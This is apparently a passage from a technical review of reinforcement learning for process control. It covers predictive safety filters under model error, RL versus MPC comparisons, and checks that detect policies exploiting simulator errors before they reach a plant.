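Suppose the cooled reactor is at 326.5 K with 0.86 moles of A per litre, and the policy proposes coolant at 302 K, the warmest setting available. With the constants used earlier, the model predicts 327.2 K after 25 seconds, above the 327 K limit. The closest setting that keeps the predicted temperature within the limit is 301.7 K. The filter also checks that the reactor can reach the safe set afterwards. Coolant at about 299.3 K in the next step would bring the reactor to 325.5 K, which is inside the safe set if a conventional controller can hold the reactor between 325 and 326 K. The filter therefore sends 301.7 K to the plant. If the policy had proposed 301 K, the filter would have left it unchanged.

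At the next step the filter starts again from a new measurement. If it can't find a full-length plan, it looks for one a step shorter. With an exact model such a plan always exists, because the unused part of the last plan, starting with coolant at 299.3 K, still works. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the horizon keeps shrinking until the reactor reaches the safe set and the conventional controller takes over. With an exact model, one successful calculation is therefore enough to keep the reactor within its limits from then on.

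### What the guarantee assumes

The probabilistic version of the filter allows for model error. Wabersich and Zeilinger require all limits to hold at all future steps with at least a chosen probability $p_S$, which is a joint chance constraint without an end date. The plan still follows a single predicted path, but the limits tighten with every step ahead. If each limit is scaled to 1, the planned state $i$ steps ahead must stay below $1-\epsilon_i$, where

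$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{\,i/2}}{1-\rho^{\,1/2}}$$

$\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can pull the plant back to its planned path. A smaller $\rho$ means faster correction. With the values in the paper's test, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, a limit of 1 shrinks to 0.98 after one step and to 0.62 after 20. After 58 steps nothing would be left, so a plant that responds slowly to correction allows only short plans.

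The theorem states that for every tightening $\epsilon$, the filter can tolerate some error size $\hat e$. The model must supply an error region for each state and action, and with probability $p_S$, all these regions must contain the true errors simultaneously and at all times. The filter then permits only plans along which the regions stay smaller than $\hat e$, and the plant must start from a state where such a plan exists. If the model's region allows errors only up to 0.1 K and the true error is 3 K, the premise about the regions is false and the theorem gives no probability.

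The theorem gives no formula for the permitted error $\hat e$. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest simulating many plants drawn from the model's probability distribution and reducing $\hat e$ until none breaks a limit. Like domain randomization, this procedure would miss a side reaction that the model leaves out.

In their test, a policy learned to swing up a simulated pendulum without overshooting the upright position by more than 5 degrees. It succeeded after eight episodes, with no violations, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learning method without the filter broke the limits.

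Some other guarantees allow a small risk of failure at each step, and these risks add up over an episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) takes this approach. A tolerance of 0.1% at each of the reactor's 60 steps would allow up to 6% of episodes to fail.

### Getting back inside the limits

Shorter plans do not help once the plant is outside its limits. Suppose the filter's model has a clean cooling coil, but the real coil transfers 10% less heat. When the reactor is at 327 K, the filter allows coolant at 301.3 K, which would hold the temperature steady in the model. The real reactor warms to about 329 K within one step. Every plan then starts above the limit, so the filter's optimization problem has no solution for any horizon.

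Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, therefore calculate the smallest unavoidable violations before filtering the action:

$$h(x) = \min_{u,\,\xi}\; \alpha\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|\xi_i\|$$

Each $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the plan may exceed the limits at step $i$, and $\alpha$ weights the violation at the end of the plan. The physical limits on the valves remain strict. The filter then solves its usual problem with the other limits relaxed by these amounts. This ensures that a solution exists, but it doesn't ensure that the plant returns to within its original limits. The method therefore also tightens the limits slightly along the plan, and the researchers prove that $h$ then falls at every step until a plan without violations exists.

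The proof assumes the model is right from then on. In the fouled reactor, the coldest coolant, 295 K, would bring the vessel back below 327 K in one step. But if the policy keeps proposing warm coolant, the filter chooses the warmest setting that would be safe if the coil were clean, and the real reactor settles more than 2 K above the limit.

### Noisy and missing measurements

Many plants measure temperature continuously but concentration only now and then. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, add an observer, a program that estimates the full state from a model and the available measurements. It also calculates an upper bound on its error:

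$$\bar e_{k+1} = \rho_o\,\bar e_k + \sigma\,\bar w$$

Old errors shrink by the factor $\rho_o$ at each step, while disturbances of size up to $\bar w$ add new ones. The filter tightens the limits to cover this error and future disturbances. With the test constants, $\rho_o = 0.67$ and $\sigma = 2.25$, the error bound settles at 6.8 times the largest disturbance.

The test simulated a mass on a spring and measured only its position. The filter kept the mass within its limits for 60 steps, whereas the unfiltered input broke them immediately. But the observer started from the exact state, and the guarantee covers only errors up to the assumed size. An engineer who wanted to cover a thermometer that reads 3 K low would have to allow for errors of 3 K and give up at least that much operating range, even while the thermometer was accurate.

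### When policy and filter share an error

The reactor simulator described earlier underestimates the temperature by 3 K, so a heat input that gives 400 K in the simulator gives 403 K in the vessel. Suppose the policy proposes that input. If the filter uses the same simulator and nothing measures the critical temperature, the filter's plan meets the 400 K limit exactly and the proposal passes unchanged. The plant's log would show no interventions, which an engineer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

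An accurate thermometer helps considerably because each plan starts from the real temperature. Suppose the vessel approaches its steady temperature exponentially and each control step lasts a tenth of the time constant. The model's error adds only $3\,(1-e^{-0.1}) = 0.29$ K per step, so a filter with relaxed limits would hold the vessel at about 400.3 K instead of 403 K. With steps as long as the time constant, it would hold the vessel at 401.9 K.

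An experiment with simulated vehicles also suggests that a filter can help even when it shares the planner's model error. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), the planner and the filter both kept their original models when the researchers lowered the friction from 1.0 to 0.70. The planner alone was unsafe on seven of 16 obstacle layouts, but with the filter active it was unsafe on only one. The filter also had to relax its limits more often, in 1.0% of steps instead of 0.16%, so more frequent relaxation can be a sign of model mismatch.

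A filter can do harm if its model has the wrong sign for an action's effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that model mismatch can lead to corrections in an inconsistent direction. For example, a filter based on the surrogate trained on the distillation column's records would cut the reflux by 0.4 to raise purity by 0.1, but the real purity would fall by 0.2. At the next step the purity would be even lower, so the filter would cut the reflux again. The paper's alternative is a critic that directly learns how each action affects safety, but a critic trained on the same records would probably learn the same wrong sign.

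Using an ensemble does not solve this problem. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build their filter from the same ensemble that trains the policy in MBPO. To prevent exploitation, they allow plans only where the ratio

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d^2}$$

is high enough, where $\sigma^2$ is the random variation and $d^2$ the disagreement between members. If the reactor's random variation is 0.2 K, a disagreement of 0.03 K at 324 K gives a ratio of 0.98, and one of 0.7 K at 330 K gives 0.08. The proof assumes that the ensemble has negligible bias wherever this ratio is high, which rules out a shared error by assumption.

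On a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone, the filter with this condition allowed fewer violations during training than an earlier ensemble filter without it. Returns were about the same as with MBPO alone. These tests used a simplified calculation that lacks the formal guarantee.

### What the remedies cost

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses the value of separate safety checks when a planner and its model share an error. One option is to give the filter its own model. In the earlier example with ten ways to run the reactor, the search favoured one whose temperature the simulator underestimated by 4.6 K on average. Suppose the filter's model is no more accurate, but its errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 K. Because the search did not select for these errors, they average zero. The filter reduces the average excess over the 400 K limit from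 4.6 K to about 1.1 K. When its model overestimates the temperature, however, the filter holds the reactor below the limit unnecessarily. This lowers the temperature by 1.2 K on average, which costs 120 euros per hour.

Independent models are hard to find because two simulators may use the same property data, and two surrogates may use the same plant records. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter by trial and error without an explicit plant model, but the filter can inherit the errors of the policy's simulator if the trials run there. *BALLAST* (2026), a system for defending industrial control networks, checks its simulated plant against a mass balance before judging each action. The same check could expose a process simulator that creates material, but not one that predicts temperatures 3 K too low.

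Tightening the limits requires no second model. A margin of 3 K would prevent the violation in the example, but would cost 300 euros per hour if the simulator turned out to be right. *DEPLOY-RL* tightens the limits of its backup controller by a fixed 15%.

Plant data can show how large the margin needs to be. In the reactor example, an accurate thermometer would show that every prediction misses by 0.29 K, and moving the limit by that amount would hold the vessel at exactly 400 K with no loss of range. Real errors vary more. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) recorded prediction errors as large as 0.1267 while preparing to fly a small drone with a filter. Because there were many outliers, they set the bound at the mean plus three standard deviations, 0.0515. This left the filter more room, but the guarantee depends on errors staying within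 the bound, and some recorded errors already exceeded it.

### A quality limit in antibody production

*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the margin while the process runs. Its simulated bioreactor produces antibodies continuously, and at least 35% of the sugars attached to them must have a pattern called G0. Profit is highest at this limit. G0 falls as the cells consume more glucose, so the filter keeps their consumption below 1.67 picomoles per cell per day, predicting three five-minute steps ahead.

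In an introductory test, the average loss from violations and excess caution was 1.43 without the filter and 1.06 with a filter that had no margin. A margin of 0.1 prevented every violation, but the loss rose to 1.28 because the process ran too far from its best operating point. In the main test, the program tried slightly wider and narrower margins, compared the losses and settled on 0.026, or 1.6% of the limit. The average loss was 0.53, compared with 1.34 without the filter. After the researchers reduced the disturbances by 30%, the program detected the change in loss and narrowed the margin to 0.021.

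This method needs no estimate of model error, so it can also compensate for an error that the policy and filter share, provided the violations show up in the measurements. But each comparison of two margins takes eight hours, and the program detects that a margin is too narrow by running with it. The resulting violations are acceptable for a quality limit, where they cost money, but not for a limit that prevents an explosion.

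The controller in this study was a simple feedback rule with random variation added to imitate exploration, not a trained policy. The filter changed the controller's output frequently, but the researchers give no intervention rate.

Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia have developed a method that adapts a robust predictive shield to uncertainty, according to TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025) build stability conditions into the learning algorithm to avoid a separate optimization. No process study appears to have measured how often a filter overrides a trained policy that relies on the same wrong model, how many violations remain and how much return is lost.

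### Policies that lean on the filter

A policy trained without a filter may keep pushing against a limit while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the controls oscillate. Engineers can avoid this by training with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such training need not reduce the final policy's performance. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a policy trained with the filter it will later use learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

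It can also come to depend on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250. Some trained with the filter and paid a penalty proportional to the square of each correction:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
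| filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the policy was almost useless without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 restored the return, but every policy still broke limits when the filter was removed. Filtering reduced the share of training steps with a violation from 82.8% to about 0.2%, although each step took about five to six times as long to compute.

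On the cooled reactor, a policy trained without such a penalty could propose 302 K at every step, and the filter would replace it with the warmest permitted setting. The reactor would then always run at the limit calculated by the filter's model, where any underestimate of the temperature would cause a violation.

Training the policy with the filter also weakens the protection that an independent model provides, because training then favours conditions where the simulator overstates the profit and the filter's model misses the violation. An engineer can prevent this by keeping the filter's model out of training, but the policy will then be trained without the corrections that the filter makes on the plant.

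## Does reinforcement learning or model predictive control cope better with a wrong model?

If a model is good enough for a predictive safety filter, an engineer could use it for model predictive control (MPC) instead and leave out the learned policy. Whether that is better depends on how each controller behaves when the model is wrong.

With a deterministic model and a long enough horizon, MPC chooses the same action in every state as the optimal policy for that model. If the simulator underestimates an unmeasured reactor temperature by 3 K, both controllers will run the vessel at 403 K instead of 400 K. The main practical difference is that reinforcement learning does most of its computation before deployment, as Lawrence and colleagues point out, whereas MPC optimizes again at every step from the latest measurement. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter,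 Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths of the two methods as nearly complementary. MPC suits processes with scarce data and a model that an optimizer can handle, while reinforcement learning suits those where engineers can generate plenty of training data.

### What replanning corrects

The cooled reactor's fouled coil transfers 10% less heat than the model assumes. If the coolant were fixed at 300.4 K, the model's setting for a vessel temperature of 325.3 K, the reactor would run away. MPC with the same model instead chooses, at each step, the coolant temperature predicted to bring the vessel to 325.3 K one step later. As the vessel warms, MPC chooses colder coolant, and the vessel settles near 327.5 K. The model then predicts a 2.2 K drop at every step, but the temperature stays constant. Replanning prevents the runaway but leaves the vessel about 2.2 K above its target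 and 0.5 K above its 327 K limit.

Offset correction can remove the rest. After each step, the controller compares its last prediction with the measurement and adds the difference to its next predictions. In the reactor, the predictions are about 2 K too low, so the controller would raise them by that amount, choose colder coolant and bring the vessel back to 325.3 K.

The distillation column from an earlier section shows when this works. Let $g$ be the true effect of reflux on purity and $m$ the effect in the model. If the column settles between steps and the disturbance stays constant, each corrected step changes the purity error $p$ to

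$$p_{\text{new}} = \left(1-\frac{g}{m}\right)p$$

With a true effect of 0.5 and a modelled effect of 0.4, the error shrinks to a quarter at each step and alternates in sign. The error dies out as long as the true effect has the same sign as the modelled effect and is less than twice as large. The surrogate fitted to feedback records had a modelled effect of −0.25, so the purity error would triple at every step. Offset correction can compensate for a large error in the size of the effect, but not for a wrong sign.

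The correction also doesn't identify the most profitable operating point. Suppose MPC maximizes profit with the surrogate that misses the degradation above 400 K. At 401 K, the measured profit falls short of the prediction. The correction subtracts that shortfall from every plan equally, so the hottest plan still has the highest predicted profit, and MPC keeps raising the temperature.

A trained policy also responds to measurements. If it lowers the coolant temperature by 2 K for every kelvin the reactor is above the target, the fouled reactor settles about 1.1 K too warm. But the policy will repeat that error in every episode until someone retrains it or adds a correction. The 2025 survey by Bloor and colleagues notes that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently eliminate steady offsets in tracking. Domain randomization can teach a policy with memory to adjust immediately, but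 only to degrees of fouling similar to those it was trained on.

### How much error MPC can tolerate

Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, prove that a controller that is optimal for a model also stabilizes the plant if the mismatch is small enough. They measure mismatch as

$$\delta = \sup_{x,u}\frac{|f(x,u)-g(x,u)|}{|x|+|u|}$$

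where $f$ is the next state in the model, $g$ the next state on the plant, and $x$ and $u$ are the state and action measured from the target steady state. The model may therefore be more wrong the further the plant is from its target, but it must be exact at the target.

In earlier results of this kind, the permitted mismatch generally shrank as the horizon grew, leaving no guarantee for an infinite horizon. The new bound does not deteriorate with the horizon because the controller drives the predicted states towards the target, which limits how far errors can accumulate. The safe horizon discussed earlier does not benefit from this effect because it must hold for every policy, including those that let errors grow.

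Moldenhauer and colleagues apply their new bound to an inverted pendulum whose model differs from the plant only through a numerical approximation, with a mismatch of about 0.0000015. The bound guarantees stability for every horizon of at least 45 steps, while an earlier bound did so only for a small range of horizons. They acknowledge that their bounds may still be fairly conservative. The guarantee in this example covers an error far smaller than a fouled coil would cause.

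The theorem also applies to an infinite horizon, so it would cover a policy that training had made exactly optimal for the model. It therefore supports MPC over reinforcement learning only because real training rarely reaches the exact optimum. The theorem also assumes a quadratic cost and no limits on the state, which leaves out the temperature and purity limits where exploitation does most damage. The fouled reactor doesn't meet the condition at the target, since holding 325.3 K takes colder coolant than the model predicts. With such an error, the guarantee weakens to settling near the target, as in the example with the 2.2 K offset.

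### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of reinforcement learning and MPC should start both controllers from the same model, because otherwise it partly measures the quality of the models. It should also give both the same information about uncertainty. In the lutein study, the policy was trained with constraint margins, while the NMPC controller used average parameters and no margins. Several of the fermentation comparisons gave the policy a similar advantage. MPC can use margins too, as the polymerization controller with 95% limits did.

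Both controllers should also receive the same measurements, because exact state readings give an advantage over noisy ones. If one controller corrects its steady offset, so should the other. Engineers should put equal effort into tuning both, since a learning algorithm with default settings or an MPC with a badly chosen horizon can perform worse for reasons unrelated to model error. Finally, they should test both controllers on a plant model that was not used to design either one, and vary the kind and size of the model error.

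No published process study appears to meet all of these conditions, but the existing comparisons still help separate the effects of training, data and model error.

### Comparisons in which MPC knew the truth

PC-Gym's tests strongly favor MPC. The NMPC reference, which Bloor and colleagues call an oracle, has the exact state as well as the perfect model and foresight mentioned in the first section. In the main comparison, the only uncertainty is measurement noise, which affects the learned policies but not the oracle. The policies were trained with the default settings of a standard software library and one random seed per algorithm.

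A policy can lose a lot of performance even without model error. On the cooled reactor, the policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) stayed slightly off two of its three concentration targets. On the extraction column, it had a large offset throughout the 60-hour episode, while the soft actor-critic (SAC) policy came close to the oracle. The PPO policy's offset must therefore have come from imperfect training. On a real plant, engineers could easily mistake the same offset for plant-model mismatch.

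*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) also compares its policies with an NMPC that has the exact model and plans 15 minutes ahead. The researchers tried 96 combinations of training settings for each of three ways of adjusting a batch recipe, then tested the best policies from 50 new starting conditions. NMPC had the shortest average batch time, which they expected because they used it as an estimate of the best possible control. Neither study measures how MPC performs with a wrong model.

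### Comparisons that start from data

When no physical model is available, both controllers have to learn from data. Oh (2024) used three simulated manufacturing processes to compare three methods that learn a process model for use in control with three that learn the value of actions. The model-learning methods needed less data, and their total cost varied less. One likely reason is that a model-learning method can learn from how every variable changed in each record, while a value-learning method has to infer the value of an action largely from a single reward.

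An earlier conference abstract, *Quantitative Comparison of Model-Free Reinforcement Learning and Data-Driven Model Based Optimal Control* (2022), describes the design of a similar study. It compares three reinforcement-learning algorithms with MPC based on a linear model, a Gaussian process or a neural network, all fitted to data. The criteria include how often each controller violates constraints and how sensitive it is to its settings. The design excludes first-principles models because a suitable one may not exist in practice. This makes the comparison fairer but removes the process knowledge that often makes MPC attractive.

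*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* reports the opposite ranking. Its data came from a rigorous simulation of a plant with varying dynamics. Offline reinforcement learning controlled the plant better than MPC with a model identified from the same data, and it needed less computation while running. The two studies are compatible if the identified model could not represent the plant's varying behaviour. A flexible policy could then beat MPC with a rigid model, and giving MPC a more flexible model might reverse the ranking again.

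*Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) reports that reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) performed about equally on a simulated bioreactor and a simulated industrial polyol process, but reinforcement learning needed less computation during operation. This advantage matters most when MPC cannot finish its optimization before the next action is due.

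### A deliberately wrong reactor model

*To Learn or Not to Learn* provides the most useful recent evidence on mismatch. The study proposes a test that engineers can run before they spend time on training. The test first uses measured data to estimate the range of errors in a model. It then simulates two MPC controllers under errors drawn from that range: an ordinary one that assumes there are none and an oracle that knows them in advance. The knowledge advantage is

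$$\kappa = \text{average of}\left(1-\frac{c_{\text{oracle}}}{c_{\text{ordinary}}}\right)$$

where $c$ is the cost of a simulated run. A value near zero means that better knowledge would hardly improve control, so the test recommends staying with MPC.

If the value is high, the test measures how strongly the model's prediction errors depend on the state and action, to check whether they follow a pattern that a controller could learn. It compares the result with data that pairs the errors from one run with the states from another. The score ranges from zero for pure noise to one for a fully predictable error.

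The researchers then trained policies to find out whether the recommendations were right. They tuned MPC and both learning algorithms automatically and averaged the policies' costs over five training runs:

| Task and model error | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | MPC cost | PPO cost | SAC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, noise in velocity | 0.11 | – | 101.4 | 131.6 | 103.5 |
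| Pole on a cart, noise in all states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 251.3 | 93.3 |
| Pole on a cart, missing friction and slope | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | diverged | 96.3 |
| Stirred-tank reactor, wrong rate constants | 0.003 | – | 1,332 | 1,346 | 1,400 |
| Drone near the ground, missing extra lift | 0.04 | – | 4.07 | 4.59 | diverged |

On the reactor, MPC beat all five policies from the better reinforcement-learning algorithm despite the wrong rate constants described earlier. *To Learn or Not to Learn* attributes this to the reactor's slow response, which gives MPC time to correct its errors.

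The best case for reinforcement learning is the cart whose model omits friction and slope, which exert a force that depends on the cart's position and speed. All five SAC policies had a lower cost than MPC. They probably trained on the true system, because they could not have learned about this force from the MPC model. If the reactor policies also trained on the true plant, they did worse than MPC despite an advantage that few engineers could give them. The better algorithm's cost was 1% higher than MPC's, while perfect knowledge would have lowered MPC's cost by only about 0.3%, so imperfect training raised the cost more than the wrong rate constants did.

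Distance from an oracle is a poor measure of a controller. With noise in all states, an oracle with perfect foresight would have cut the cost by an average of 88%, but no controller can foresee random noise, and neither learning algorithm improved on MPC.

The study also reviews two earlier comparisons from outside the process industries that related the outcome to the size of the model error. Lin and colleagues (2021) found that reinforcement learning outperformed MPC in adaptive cruise control when the modelling error was large and performed similarly when it was small. Koryakovskiy and colleagues (2017) found that NMPC controlled a pendulum on a cart better when they could remove the error by identifying the system's parameters. When they could not, reinforcement learning performed better once the error passed a break-even point. Such a point should exist whenever the policy learns from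 something more accurate than the MPC model. If both start from the same wrong model, a larger error gives the policy no obvious advantage.

The test took about nine minutes for the reactor, while tuning and training the better algorithm took two and a half hours. The test took more than two hours for a chain of masses and springs with ten measured outputs, so it may be too slow for a large plant. A high score means only that reinforcement learning may help.

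The test also relies on the model's errors showing up in the measured data. The reflux surrogate fits its records perfectly, so the estimated errors and the knowledge advantage would both be zero. The test would then favor MPC, even though MPC with offset correction would triple the purity error at each step.

### Integral action in learned controllers

Conventional feedback controllers avoid steady offsets through integral action, which keeps changing the action for as long as an error remains. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, the policy is a neural network that sets the gains of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller instead of choosing actions directly. At each step, the PID controller changes the action by

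$$\Delta u = K_p\,\Delta e + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\,e\,\Delta t + K_p\,\tau_d\,\frac{\Delta^2 e}{\Delta t}$$

where $e$ is the distance from the target, $\Delta e$ its latest change and $\Delta^2 e$ the change in that change. The network chooses the gain $K_p$ and the time constants $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$. The middle term provides the integral action.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated reactor that converts A into the product B, and B into an unwanted C. The test included a target for B slightly below the range used in training. The combined controller scored −1.33, compared with −1.77 for a PID controller with fixed gains and −2.08 for a policy without the PID structure. The researchers call the advantage over fixed gains marginal and suggest that the fixed gains may have been fitted too closely to the training targets.

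In a harder test, the target for B rose close to the highest concentration the reactor could reach. Near that point, hotter coolant stops increasing B and starts to destroy it, so the effect of the action changes sign. The learned controller became unstable because it kept a large positive gain, although its permitted range included negative ones. It scored −4.04, compared with −6.81 for fixed gains. Further training that included this region improved the learned controller's score to −2.07. As with the reflux surrogate, integral action failed when the sign was wrong, and only experience of the right region corrected the failure. These tests had no MPC baseline, and training and testing used the same simulator equations.

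A fusion experiment offers a comparison across different models. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, controlled the height of a hot plasma that magnetic fields hold in place. Their model-based controller was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a fixed feedback rule calculated in advance from a linear model. It does not replan as MPC does. The researchers designed the LQR and trained the policy on a reconstruction of one plasma discharge, then tested both on a reconstruction of another. The target height rose by 50 mm and returned to its starting value within a quarter of a second. The table shows the tracking error, weighted by elapsed time, in units of $10^{-5}$ m·s²:

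| Controller | Without integral action | With integral action |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 96.1 | 9.2 |
| Learned policy | 14.1 | 3.1 |
| PID | – | 6.7 |

Integral action removed the LQR's large steady offset and reduced its error by 90%. It also reduced the policy's error by 78%. Adding it to only one of the controllers could have made that controller look better than the other.

The comparison still gives the policy an advantage, because it trained on the full 386-state model of the plasma and its surrounding conductors, while the LQR's model has two states. A policy later ran on the real machine for more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable while it was in control. In seven of those discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as the existing PID controller's.

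### Combining the two

Reiter and colleagues describe three main ways to combine reinforcement learning with MPC. MPC can act as an expert whose decisions train a policy, it can be part of the policy itself, or it can help estimate the value of a state. When MPC is part of the policy, a common approach is to add a critic's estimate of all later costs to the end of a short plan, much as MBPO does with its short rollouts. This would help on the distillation column, where a short plan counts the extra steam but misses most of the gain in purity. However, the optimizer can then exploit errors in the critic as well as in the model.

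Another option is to divide the work by time scale. The 2025 survey describes a design in which a policy sets economic targets and MPC moves the plant towards them while enforcing the limits. The policy's mistakes then mostly cost money, if the MPC model is accurate near the limits. In Zhang and Li's design, a learning agent keeps updating the parameters of an MPC model as the catalyst loses activity. This addresses one of MPC's main weaknesses, a model that goes out of date, and keeps MPC's explicit treatment of limits.

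Reinforcement learning can choose a model's parameters to give the best control instead of the best fit to data. The difference matters when the model's equations are wrong, because refitting then only redistributes the error according to which operating conditions the data cover. Researchers who used reinforcement learning to tune an MPC model in 2024 got better control than with the original model or one identified again from data.

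For the reactor whose surrogate omits degradation above 400 K, an agent could find that 400 K is the best upper temperature limit for MPC by adjusting the limit and observing the actual profit. But it would have to run the plant slightly above 400 K at least once, which would be too dangerous where overheating could cause a runaway.

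## How can exploitation be detected before a policy reaches the plant?

An engineer can look for false gains before a policy controls the plant. The easiest checks need only the training simulator, while later ones need a second model, plant records or access to the running plant.

### Smaller steps and tighter tolerances

The engineer freezes the trained policy and reruns its episodes with shorter time steps and tighter solver tolerances. The policy must keep acting at its original intervals, because changing them would change the controller being tested. Aoshima and Servin (2024), in *Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain*, use the term self-consistency error for the difference between a simulation and a rerun of the same model at the finest possible settings.

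In the earlier vessel, with a rate constant of 1 per minute, a one-minute Euler step cools the contents to the coolant temperature. If they start 100 K above that temperature, steps of 30, 15 and 7.5 seconds leave them 25.0, 31.6 and 34.4 K above it after a minute. The exact figure is 36.8 K, so halving the step once removes most of the false gain.

Aoshima and Servin caution that a small self-consistency error proves little if the reference run is itself wrong. This would happen if the equations omitted an azeotrope, for example. They also note that a large error may have a physical cause. At the cooled reactor's unstable steady state of 350 K, a difference of 0.001 K between two runs would grow to about 5 K in three minutes, even with an excellent solver. Aoshima and Servin therefore recommend looking at how fast the runs separate at the start.

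*Continuous-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made a similar comparison on a simulated pole on a cart. It ran twenty policies, some good and some poor, from the same starting states with several solvers, and compared the results with those of a very accurate solver. Solvers that adjust their own step and fixed-step solvers with enough intermediate steps both had practically no error. For a plant, the test should include the trained policy.

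### Mass and energy balances

For every simulated step, the engineer can calculate how much material the software has created:

$$e = m_{\text{end}} - m_{\text{start}} - m_{\text{fed}} + m_{\text{withdrawn}}$$

The same sum works for each chemical element and for energy. The energy balance should use one property model for all streams. If units use different models, each unit can balance under its own model while spurious heat appears between units.

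The error matters more when it is large relative to the predicted gain. Suppose a policy yields 2% more product than the existing controller in simulation. The simulation erroneously creates material equal to 1.5% of the product under the new policy and 0.1% under the existing controller. If all this material counts as product, 1.4 of the 2 percentage points are false.

A program can also run this check during training. In *ReLaTS* (2026), which simulates stars and other bodies moving under gravity, a learned policy chooses the time step. When the energy error jumps, the program repeats the step with a smaller time step. This reduced energy errors by orders of magnitude with little extra computation. But many faults don't violate conservation of mass or energy, including an equilibrium ratio that is 16% too high.

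### Replay in a second simulator

A second simulator that wasn't used in training can expose such faults. *E2E-Fly* (2026) uses this check for drones, running policies unchanged in another simulator before real flights. In a process simulator, swapping the property package may be enough. If the training package treats a mixture as ideal, one with activity coefficients could reveal a missing azeotrope. The disagreement doesn't show which package is right, but the engineer can use it to decide what to measure in the laboratory. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both packages may rely on the same data.

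A large disagreement between simulators may do little harm. Aoshima and Servin tuned a controller for digging gravel in a fast simulator, which predicted 416 kg per second. They also used a much finer simulator, about 10,000 times slower, in which the best setting achieved 366 kg per second. The setting tuned in the fast simulator came within 2% of that. In ten further tests, the predictions differed by 16% on average and the loss in performance was 5%. But each search varied the controller's settings along a single line, which left far less room for exploitation than a neural network has.

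Engineers should compare the two simulators on the actions that training favours. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that search for actions with a high learned reward. Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the learned reward still matched 75 to 97% of held-out preference judgements. They prove that the true gain from a gentle search is proportional to the correlation between learned and true scores across the planner's candidates. Their safest remedy, which used 100 ranked pairs of these candidates to set the strength of the search, prevented most of the damage but did not improve on the starting policy. It kept 86 to 94% of that policy's return on two tasks.

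The errors in that study were in the reward, but the proof applies to any wrong estimate of the return. An engineer could therefore score 100 small variations of a trained policy in both simulators. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is zero or negative, the second simulator provides no evidence that further training would improve the policy.

### Distance from recorded operation

The engineer should compare the policy's states and actions with plant records to see which have occurred before, checking combinations as well as individual ranges. In the distillation column's records, whenever purity is 0.1 below its usual value, reflux is 0.4 above its usual value. The policy trained on the misleading surrogate would cut the reflux at that purity. The low purity and the reduced reflux may each lie within their recorded ranges, but they have never occurred together.

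Epistemic uncertainty can serve the same purpose for a learned model, but *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* adds that the model must be flexible enough to represent the plant. A linear surrogate of a nonlinear process is not flexible enough.

A policy almost always has to depart from past operation to improve on it, as with the shorter polyol batch, so distance alone is not evidence of exploitation. The check is most useful for choosing which conditions to examine in a second simulator or a laboratory.

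### Perturbed parameters

The engineer can also change the simulator's parameters one at a time and check whether the policy still outperforms the existing controller. In the earlier azeotrope example, a 5% change in one activity coefficient makes the 95% product unattainable. If the measurements used to estimate that coefficient have an uncertainty of 5% or more, the engineer can't rely on the predicted revenue.

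Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a simulation optimization bias for policies trained on $n$ randomly drawn simulators:

$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, $\hat J_n$ is the average return over the $n$ simulators, and $J$ is the average over all simulators that could have been drawn. This is the selection effect from the hundred recipes. Muratore and colleagues detect it by training reference policies on newly drawn simulators and measuring how far the candidate falls short of them on those simulators. They repeat the training with more simulators until an upper confidence bound on the shortfall is small enough.

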